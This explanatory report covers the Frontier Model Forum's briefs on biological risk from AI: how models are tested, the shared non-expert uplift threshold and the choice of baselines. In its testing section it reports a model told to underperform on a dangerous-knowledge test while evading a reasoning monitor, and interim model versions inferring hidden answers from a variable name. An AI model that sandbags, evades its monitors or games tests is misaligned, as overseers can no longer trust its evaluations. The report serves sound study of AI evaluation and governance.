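# The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological risk, and the AI industry's joint positions on it

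## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and why does it work on biology?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which six American companies work together on the safety of their most advanced AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI fund it and supply its board. Since December 2024 the Forum has published a series of short papers, called issue briefs, on the danger that an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon. They cover how to test a model for that danger, when a model needs stronger protection against misuse, and how much a company should disclose about its tests. The Forum also funds research and runs a private channel for its members to share information about threats.

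### Founders, members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, set four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and other companies, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The first three remain as the Forum's mandates, which its *Our mission* page listed in September 2026 as best practice and standards, the science of AI safety and security, and information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum has dropped the fourth objective. It now concentrates on large risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

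Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said they had shown that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making safety measures part of that work. Its *Membership* page lists the fuller conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, support outside research, and show that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

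A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at the state of the art, "general-purpose" meaning that it can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The founders' first definition covered models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, took in only models that nobody had yet built. The Forum has since settled on a looser test for membership: a general-purpose model counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify, and the Forum says that it drew the definition widely on purpose, to bring in more participants. Legislators wanted a line that does not move. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, EU law flags models at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set the mark at 10²⁶. (FLOP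 are floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic that go into training a model.)

Although the definition is wide, the Forum has only six members. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on University of Cambridge research into Boko Haram militants' use of AI tools, including to design explosive devices. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose makers belong to the Forum, and Grok and DeepSeek, whose makers do not. Agreements among the six members about biology therefore don't prevent a determined user from turning to other companies' models.

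Chris Meserole has run the Forum since October 2023, when Reuters (2023) reported his appointment. He previously directed the AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees him, and membership fees fund the organisation. When he was appointed, the companies and their partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for outside research.

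The Forum's public account of its governance describes a role only for the member companies, although the founders had planned to include outsiders. In July 2023 they promised an advisory board that would represent a range of backgrounds, and Reuters reported the same plan that October. In 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, as a future plan. The current page does not mention the board, though the Forum may have convened one without advertising it.

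Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, a Fortune report published on the day of the launch, called the Forum a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does not lobby. This is its own policy, not a legal requirement, because it is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce and allows them to lobby.

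In practice, the line between the Forum's work and policy advocacy is thin. In Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Forum's director said he would not advocate specific policy measures. Some pages later, he gave policymakers the mild advice to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones. Four of the six executives whom the companies quoted when they founded or joined the Forum held posts in global affairs or public policy.

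### Why biology

The founders' 2023 statement mentioned biology only as a field that would benefit from AI, through the early detection of cancer. By August 2024 the Forum had begun to organise itself by type of danger, and it reported that it had set up several workstreams, its word for standing programmes on one subject. By March 2025 its *Updates* page listed four: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Safety Frameworks.

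The Frontier Model Forum works on biology because, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, frontier AI holds promise for medicine and the life sciences but could also amplify existing biological threats and introduce new ones. This is hard to manage because useful and dangerous knowledge largely overlap. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. Removing biology from a model would ruin it for the researchers a company hopes to serve, so the company instead has to judge how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do.

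That addition is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources open to them. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If only 10 in the second group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, even if the model discussed virology fluently. Uplift therefore depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. In June 2025, the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a laboratory study of this kind, comparing novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The Forum had by then been publishing briefs on biological risk for half a year, without its own answer on whether the uplift was real.

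Much of the worry concerns small groups without scientific training. Several specialists who spoke to The Irish Times pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on Tokyo's trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The concern is that AI could lower the barriers for a similar group. But sarin is a chemical agent, so the case is better evidence of what a small group may want than of what it could achieve with a pathogen. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which works on these dangers and develops tests of what models know about virology, told the newspaper that he expected AI to cause alarm over biology within a year, as Anthropic's Mythos model had over hacking.

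The companies probably also have commercial reasons to work together, though the Forum does not give them. An attack that involved one company's model would lead to regulation of all of them, and a company that blocks biological questions more strictly than its rivals risks losing scientists as customers.

The Forum asked the workstream to develop shared understandings of threat models, tests and safeguards, and common approaches to thresholds. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and at which step AI would help. A threshold is the level of capability at which a company must act. To do this, the Forum draws on its member companies' biologists and on outside specialists in fields such as virology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness.

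Some defences against a biological attack are outside AI companies' control. An attacker needs physical material as well as information, and one way to get it is to order it. DNA synthesis screening is the practice of checking orders for made-to-order genetic material, and the customers who place them, before anything ships. This is done by the firms that make the DNA, not by AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, counts such screening among the societal safeguards, which can stop an attack after a model has helped the attacker.

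### Biosafety, biosecurity and what the Forum holds back

The Forum's vocabulary can be misleading. Specialists usually distinguish biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which concerns accidents, errors and other unintended harm. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman draw this distinction in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. The two overlap in practice. For example, a laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous samples makes theft harder and reduces accidents.

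The Forum often writes "biosafety" when it means protection against misuse. The workstream's stated aim is to advance the biosafety of AI models, and the Forum's brief on when a model needs stronger safeguards against malicious users is titled *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. Its July 2026 brief uses "biosecurity" instead. The difference matters. Sudarshan and Hersman argue that assessments of AI have concentrated on deliberate attacks and neglected accidents, while AI is drawing under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists into advanced biological work. Readers could infer from the Forum's titles that it has filled this gap, but it has not.

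The Forum is also more cautious about what it publishes on biology than on most of its other subjects. It mentions two kinds of risk. An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone do harm, such as a detailed account of which step in making a pathogen defeats most amateurs. An attention hazard is the risk of pointing would-be attackers towards an idea they might otherwise have missed. The Forum's rule is to publish material on AI and biological threats only after review by experts in the field. It has applied similar caution to the research it supports. In June 2025 it was holding back a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats until a hazard review was complete, and it let an independent board of biosafety and national security experts decide when to release the results of the laboratory study.

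The caution is reasonable, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a vague passage in a brief is withholding a dangerous detail or covering a disagreement among six companies. On the workstream's page, the Forum does not name the experts who review its briefs or indicate what they have removed.

### The biological briefs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five issue briefs devoted to biology:

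- 20 December 2024: *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, on the kinds of test.
- 18 March 2025: *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, on what to disclose about the tests.
- 12 May 2025: *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, on when a model needs stronger safeguards.
- 30 July 2025: *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, on the safeguards themselves.
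- 31 July 2026: *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, on AI systems that can operate specialised biological software with little human help.

The first four biological briefs came out in under eight months, and the fifth followed a year later. In between, the Forum published a technical report on cyber risks, briefs on the security of AI agents and on the copying of models by rivals, and a research update on nuclear security. Technical reports are its more substantial format, and of the five it has issued, one is devoted to cyber risk and none to biology. Four of the five biological briefs, including the most recent, have "preliminary" in their titles. A brief of 7 July 2026 on testing models in several languages is also relevant to biology, since it covers CBRN risks in general.

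As of 10 September 2026, the July brief was the newest item the Forum had listed. The Forum has since published a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards, and is taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scheme is about cyberattacks. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it yields nothing that an attacker could not already get from existing models and tools, an idea familiar from work on biological risk.

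### What the Forum cannot do

The briefs are advice, and members do not have to follow them. The Forum has no stated power to inspect a member's work, demand its test results or impose a penalty, and its governance and membership pages describe no procedure for expulsion. The agreement under which members share information about threats is also voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The conditions of entry are the closest thing to a rule, and they are loose. An applicant must show that its safety reviews could delay a release, but the Forum does not specify how dangerous a model must be before they do. Stronger powers would also fit poorly with the Forum's structure, because the board disciplining a member would consist of that member and five other companies, most of them its competitors.

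Members have set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published company policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In a July 2025 brief, the Forum reported that all its members had described measures against large-scale misuse in these frameworks, following the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges that AI companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit. Each company writes its own framework and decides when to revise it.

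In the December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole credits the Forum with a key role in pioneering these frameworks, but the dates support a more modest claim. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first pilot began that September, a month before the Forum had a director. The Forum's first brief on what a framework should contain dates from November 2024. METR has counted twelve developers with such policies, including Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, which are not Forum members.

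## How does the Forum say a model's biological risk should be tested?

The Frontier Model Forum has published a way of classifying tests and leaves the choice of tests to each company. Its first biological brief, from December 2024, classifies tests by method (how the testers work) and by domain (the kind of ability they look for), with three methods and four domains. The brief's appendix lists eighteen published tests by method alone. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-team exercises and six used controlled studies, with some tests counted under two methods.

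### Three methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks given to every model, so testers can compare models and repeat the test cheaply, usually with automatic grading. Some benchmarks are agentic, meaning the model has to work through a series of steps on its own, often with software tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the company describes its tests of the model, contains a typical example. OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write out 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, with three questions about each. Each question describes an experiment that failed because someone made a mistake, and the model has to find the mistake. Twelve independent experts took the same test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%.

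That score shows what the model can do with a well-posed problem, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to act on a right one. Benchmarks can also have technical flaws. In a test on proteins, OpenAI hid from the model how many of five candidates were correct, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the test software. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doubts one of its own automated tests because the grading can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not.

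A model can also score low on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge that is on the Forum's list of eighteen, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform deliberately, not that it is inclined to. Still, a low score is less reassuring than it was in 2024. The Forum's brief does not cover deliberate underperformance.

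In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. They follow up on the model's answers and change tactics, which lets them find risks that nobody had thought to write a question about. Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1, then rate how much the model had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third rated it 0.

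The results from panels this small depend heavily on who is on them. There is no control group working without the model, so each expert has to estimate what they would have managed alone. Experts are also imperfect stand-ins for novices. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, so an expert panel may overstate how far a novice would get with the model. It may also understate how much a novice would learn from the model, since experts already know much of the material.

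A controlled study measures uplift directly, usually against a baseline of web search. Participants can work on paper, on a computer or in a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a study that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

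This is the only one of the three methods that can separate the model's contribution from what people could have done without it. Its weakness is that the tasks differ from building a weapon, since participants may only write a plan, and a laboratory study has to use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can test a person building a bioweapon. The result also holds only for the model, participants and time limit that the researchers chose.

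### Why testers remove the safeguards first

A company can run most of these tests on a model with or without its safeguards. The Forum says testers usually look for biological capability after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, but before the company adds protections against misuse. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a companion brief published the same day, calls this a maximal capability evaluation. It is meant to find the most the model could do if misused, and so which safeguards it needs. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a user with a good jailbreak, or a thief with a copy of the model, could get that answer. The Forum adds that testers should consider a specific attacker, because an adversary with unlimited resources is not a useful standard.

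Refusals can badly distort a model's score. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, and it scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The first figure is probably too low, and the second is an upper limit because the model may not have known every answer it withheld. The experts scored 80%, so whether Astra beat them depends on how one counts the refusals.

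Anthropic deals with this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. That is closer to what the Forum recommends, but the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and it was an earlier snapshot than the released model. Testers also found it overconfident, a flaw that Anthropic thinks may be worse in this version than in the released one.

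Safeguard evaluations come later and measure how much harmful help a model still gives once the protections are in place. They apply to any of the four domains. The Forum recommends repeating them whenever a company changes the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. OpenAI's card describes one such test, which uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, some of them about biology. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past the refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had held back from Astra's training, to see whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI ran the prompts without the filters it uses in its products, so the test covers one layer of protection.

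The Forum's categories overlap. It lists safeguard evaluations as a type of benchmark and later uses the term for some domain tests. It also defines red-teaming partly by its emphasis on whether safeguards hold, which does not fit Anthropic's expert exercise, because those experts worked with a model without safeguards.

### Four domains and six steps

The first domain is scientific knowledge, meaning general facts and concepts in biology. Scientific reasoning covers research skills such as reviewing literature and interpreting figures. Hazardous biological knowledge is the detailed information needed for a particular step in creating a threat, including tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. The last domain, automated processes, covers a model's ability to carry out such steps itself.

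Within the domain of hazardous knowledge, the Forum divides the creation of a threat into six steps:

1. ideation
2. design
3. acquisition
4. build
5. release
6. amplify

The last step concerns an attack's social impact rather than its physical effects. The Forum adapted the list from earlier work, including a five-step version by OpenAI.

A test usually covers one step, but an attacker has to complete every step to cause physical harm. Leaving "amplify" aside, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps and a 2% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁴ × 0.02, or 0.125%. A model that makes one of the easier steps certain doubles the overall chance to 0.25%. A model that raises the hardest step from 2% to 50% multiplies the overall chance by 25, to about 3%. Both models would do well on a test of the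 step they help with, but the second is far more dangerous.

Small gains can also accumulate. A model that raised the chance of success by half at each of five steps, for example from 50% to 75% at one and from 2% to 3% at another, would multiply the overall chance by 1.5⁵, or between seven and eight, although no single test would show a large gain. These figures only illustrate how gains multiply, since real attackers can retry a failed step and real steps depend on one another.

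Such a calculation requires knowing which step is the hardest. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. OpenAI chose its tests based on the hypothesis that laboratory skill is the main bottleneck for novices. If that hypothesis is wrong, even good tests will not reveal the error, because they will be testing the wrong step.

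### Where current tests fall in the grid

The table sorts a handful of tests from 2026 by the Forum's domains. This takes some judgement, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic labels its tests that way. A dash means that neither company's September list of biological tests has an obvious candidate for that cell.

| Domain | Benchmark | Red-team exercise | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | – | – | – |
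| Scientific reasoning | OpenAI's questions on errors in published protocols | – | – |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | OpenAI's 60 know-how questions | Anthropic's expert panels | Anthropic's virology trial, on an earlier model |
| Automated processes | Anthropic's long virology tasks | – | – |

In the two long virology tasks, an AI system must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, on a computer and without help. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The virology trial used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of that model's system card, gives a mean score of 0.27 for the control group and a highest mean of 0.68, for the model in an agentic set-up. Participants who used the model still made an average of 4.3 critical failures.

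Some of the dashes are harmless, because a controlled study of whether AI improves people's general knowledge of biology would provide little evidence about weapons. The scarcity of entries in the last column is more serious. Neither September card reports a new controlled study of biological uplift. OpenAI refers to its previous laboratory studies, and Anthropic states that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Entries were already rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. The Forum's appendix had already listed controlled studies by OpenAI and Meta, so the Institute presumably applied a stricter standard or looked only at recent models.

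The Forum's definition of automated processes includes work in the physical world, such as a model directing laboratory equipment, but the companies' tests for them take place on computers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, also had Astra rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, again on a computer. Neither company lists a benchmark devoted to release or amplification, two of the six steps, though either might have reasons not to publish one.

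Some tests don't fit well into any cell. Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the plant pathologist teams on every measure. The test resembles a controlled study, but every team had the model. The only evidence of how they would have done without it is that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible.

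### Why benchmarks wear out and laboratory studies lag

A benchmark saturates when its scores stop distinguishing one model from the next. The questions stay the same while the models improve, and questions that appear online can end up in the data companies use to train new models. OpenAI believes that two of its four tests of laboratory know-how may be saturated and is considering dropping them. On the 60-question test, Astra's adjusted score of 90% was similar to those of earlier models, which could mean that the models are equally capable or that the test can no longer measure the difference between them.

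Writing harder questions helps for a while, but someone has to know the answers. OpenAI has retired a test that scored the model's DNA designs against other software's predictions, since a high score might come from copying that software's mistakes. Its three newest tests use unpublished experimental results from outside scientists, which makes them harder to cheat on but also means that good benchmarks increasingly require laboratory work. OpenAI describes the pass marks for these tests as preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

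Laboratory studies with human participants avoid saturation, but they need trained supervisors, equipment, materials and weeks of people's time. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that jumps in hacking ability are easy to detect, while in biology a company would typically need "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". By the time the results appear, the company may have replaced the model.

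They also need many participants, because success is rare. In the wet-lab trial that the Forum supported, only nine of 153 novices finished the core tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If 6% of people succeed without AI and a model doubles that to 12%, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A smaller trial can rule out a very large effect, but a finding of "no significant uplift" does not rule out a smaller effect that would still be alarming.

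### What the Forum left open

The taxonomy gives companies, governments and outside testers common terms. This was useful in 2024, when a "biological evaluation" could mean a multiple-choice quiz or a two-day exercise with human participants. The Forum presented it as a preliminary description of the field and expected people to need new types of test. The taxonomy did not set pass marks, require any test or rank the methods by the strength of their evidence.

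Without common pass marks, companies can judge results differently even when they use the same questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum helped to fund, OpenAI compares its models with the top fifth of experts, at 31%, and Anthropic with the average expert, at 22.1%. Scoring methods also differ. OpenAI counts Astra's refusals as correct answers and reports 63.11%, while SecureBio leaves out refused questions and got 57.8% from a pre-release version. These differences don't change the conclusion today, because the models score far above both marks, but a model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's mark and below OpenAI's.

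Because there is no required set of tests, a company can also decide for itself when to skip the expensive ones. Anthropic says it omitted some uplift trials because they would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is sensible for a minor update, but the company making the judgement also wants to release the model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and to work with third parties on new ones.

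The Forum does not rank the kinds of evidence, which is its most consequential omission because they can conflict. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI help outscored unaided experts on the virology test, 28% to 22%, but AI gave novices no significant advantage in the wet-lab trial. The benchmark may overstate the danger, or the trial may have been too small and its models too old. Because of Astra's benchmark results, OpenAI treats it as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but says laboratory studies may change that conclusion. Acting on benchmarks unless laboratory studies contradict them is a defensible rule, but the Forum has not proposed a rule for its members.

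In the 2024 brief, the Forum promised to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy next, in order to find gaps in the tests. As of 10 September 2026, its listed publications included no document devoted to this. The closest is a July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools, in which the Forum distinguishes between non-expert attackers, expert attackers and AI systems that act with little human control, and calls for testing models and biological tools together. The brief does not connect these threats to the methods and domains of 2024, and its footnotes do not cite the earlier taxonomy. The Forum may have done the mapping in private, since a public list of untested threats could be an information hazard. Without a published mapping, outsiders have no agreed way to tell which empty cells in the taxonomy are dangerous gaps and which don't need tests.

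## At what point do the companies agree that a model needs stronger safeguards?

The six companies agree that a model needs closer scrutiny, and probably stronger safeguards, once it would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum reported this agreement on 12 May 2025 in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which calls this point the non-expert uplift threshold. The companies have not agreed how much help counts as significant or what to compare it with, so two of them could run identical tests on one model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

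Companies set thresholds in advance because a finished model is hard to hold back. Anthropic describes this as an "if-then" commitment. If a model's abilities in an area such as biology pass a certain level, the company brings in stricter protection against misuse and theft. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" in biology needs strong safeguards against misuse before release and tighter security during development. At "Critical", the next level up, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

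### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum had described the main kinds of threshold in a general brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, in February 2025. It compared four kinds for biology.

A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training, like the FLOP figures in EU, Californian and New York law. A company knows how much it used before it tests the model. But processing power is a poor predictor of biological danger, since a very large model may have learned little virology, while a much smaller one trained on biological data could help design a pathogen.

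A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical one might forbid any model from adding more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can estimate the risk with much confidence. Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to supply a reliable starting rate, and the risk also depends on how many people want to carry one out.

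A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can design new pathogens with pandemic potential on its own. An outcome-based threshold is defined by a scenario, such as a non-expert making a bioweapon, and testers judge how much the model would help someone carry it out. The Forum cites Meta's framework as an example of this approach.

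Most companies use capability thresholds for biology. The Forum defends these as a compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risks and indicate danger better than a FLOP count does. This defence works well for the Forum's example of a model that designs pathogens, because testers can examine the model alone. It works less well for the threshold the companies share, uplift to non-experts, which testers cannot measure by examining the model alone. The shared threshold therefore keeps much of the difficulty that capability thresholds are meant to avoid. The Forum partly concedes this when it describes the shared threshold as a "capability or outcome-based threshold".

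### What the companies agreed on

The Forum reached the consensus by comparing its members' published safety frameworks and holding discussions with people from universities, industry and government. It found that the frameworks mostly contained slight variations on one idea. The Forum is concerned with specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction that meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would normally need.

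The consensus is thus a description of six separate policies, and the members did not adopt a common text.

Because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Frontier Model Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the risks further or add safeguards, and considering it together with other thresholds. A model can cross the threshold without anyone concluding that novices can now build weapons. That is sensible for an early trigger, which should go off before the danger is certain. The threshold's limited role also made agreement easier, since a company can accept the threshold without accepting any particular safeguard.

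### Six versions of the threshold

The appendix to the brief quotes each member's threshold as it stood in May 2025. If a company has several tiers, the table gives the one closest to the shared threshold.

| Company | Who receives the help | Compared with | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Material uplift, enough to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably |
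| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic scientific or technical education, with funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated | Significant help with dual-use protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Research and tools currently available | Enough to succeed at complex workflows and carry out laboratory protocols consistently |
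| Microsoft (Critical) | A low-skilled actor | Not stated | Significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |

The companies describe different kinds of attacker. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background, and Anthropic's attacker might have a science degree. Microsoft calls a person with that education medium-skilled, and puts meaningful help for them in its "High" tier, below "Critical". Amazon's description covers anyone from an engineer to someone with no science background. Google DeepMind describes the attacker's resources instead of their skill, so a trained virologist with little money could qualify.

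The companies also differ on how much of an attack the model has to help with. Anthropic's 2025 wording joins the stages with "or", so help with obtaining a weapon would be enough. Amazon's joins production and deployment with "and", and requires that the person can do both reliably. Suppose a model could guide a science graduate through making a small amount of a known toxin but gave no useful help with spreading it. That model would reach OpenAI's "High" threshold and probably Anthropic's CBRN-3, but not Amazon's. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's would depend on whether so little toxin could cause mass casualties.

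Some of these differences are probably unintentional, since the companies wrote their frameworks separately. Amazon's safety team, for example, would be unlikely to ignore a model that helped graduates make toxins. But the exact wording matters most when a test result is close to the threshold and a release date is near.

### How much help is "significant"

Every company describes the uplift with an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of the six thresholds in the appendix contains a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement here, which may make it hard to compare results between companies. It suggested that members might later agree on a definition, but had listed no brief devoted to one among its publications by September 2026.

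A definition would have to specify how to measure uplift before it could set a threshold. In a hypothetical case, one model raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another raises it from 40% to 55%. The first model quadruples the rate, while the second multiplies it by less than 1.4 but adds many more successes. A company that looked at ratios would worry more about the first model, and a company that looked at percentage points would worry more about the second. The Forum also counts savings in time and resources, so a model could provide uplift without changing the success rate.

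It is also unclear how many novices a model has to help to reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that OpenAI's "High" level could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair, because a model that helped one novice in 10,000 make a weapon would meet a literal reading of the threshold. A company that had a typical novice in mind would release the same model without stronger safeguards.

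OpenAI has since given the clearest public indication of what "meaningful" means. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written partly to comply with Californian and EU rules, gives examples for each of three CBRN tiers. The first tier already includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. A model reaches the second tier, which has the same wording as "High", when its answers resemble a conversation with a specialist, would be hard for a non-specialist to find on the open internet or in manuals, and lead to successful troubleshooting. These examples are more useful to an evaluator than the word "meaningful" alone, but they don't indicate how often the troubleshooting has to succeed.

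### The choice of baseline

In May 2025, the companies were measuring uplift against three different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so everything a chatbot contributed counted as uplift. Anthropic used online resources from 2023. Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test, including other companies' AI models.

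An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Researchers ask novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a step in making a pathogen. The success rate is 4% with the tools of 2021, 6% with the web resources of 2023, and 12% with today's free tools. A company then gives its new model to another group, and 15% succeed. The last column of the table shows roughly how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

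| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 15% | 3.75 times | 110 |
| Web resources of 2023 | 6% | 15% | 2.5 times | 180 |
| Today's free tools | 12% | 15% | 1.25 times | 2,040 |

If every company regarded a doubling as significant, the same 15% would put the model over the line at a company that used 2021 or 2023 as its baseline, but not at one that used today's tools. The baseline also affects whether a trial would detect the uplift. A trial with 200 people in each group would probably detect the difference from 2021 or 2023, but it would very likely miss the difference from today's tools.

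A baseline that moves with the market has a further weakness, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a shifting goalpost. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by a quarter over the free tools of its day, and its abilities then become freely available. The rate would go from 12% to 15%, and then to about 19%, 23% and 29%. Every company could truthfully report that its model had added little, yet novices would end up succeeding more than seven times as often as they did in 2021.

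A fixed baseline year has the opposite problem. In the example, today's free tools already triple the success rate of 2021, so any model that matched them would count as providing large uplift. A company would have to put its full safeguards on a model that gave an attacker nothing new, and legitimate biologists would have more of their questions refused. Over time, nearly every capable model would exceed the threshold, so it would no longer help identify the models that deserve the most attention. The Forum itself worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible to last.

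Researchers in 2026 cannot easily recreate the resources available in 2021. They can bar a control group from using chatbots, but the web now contains newer manuals and papers, and search engines answer many questions with AI-written summaries. A company that promises to compare its model with 2021 resources therefore has to estimate part of the comparison.

Measuring risk against a fixed year shows how much AI has raised the danger in total, which a government needs to know to plan its defences. Measuring it against today's tools shows how much one more release would add, which is closer to the decision a company faces. Publishing both figures would let outsiders see which one a company had relied on. The Forum left the choice between them open and did not recommend publishing both.

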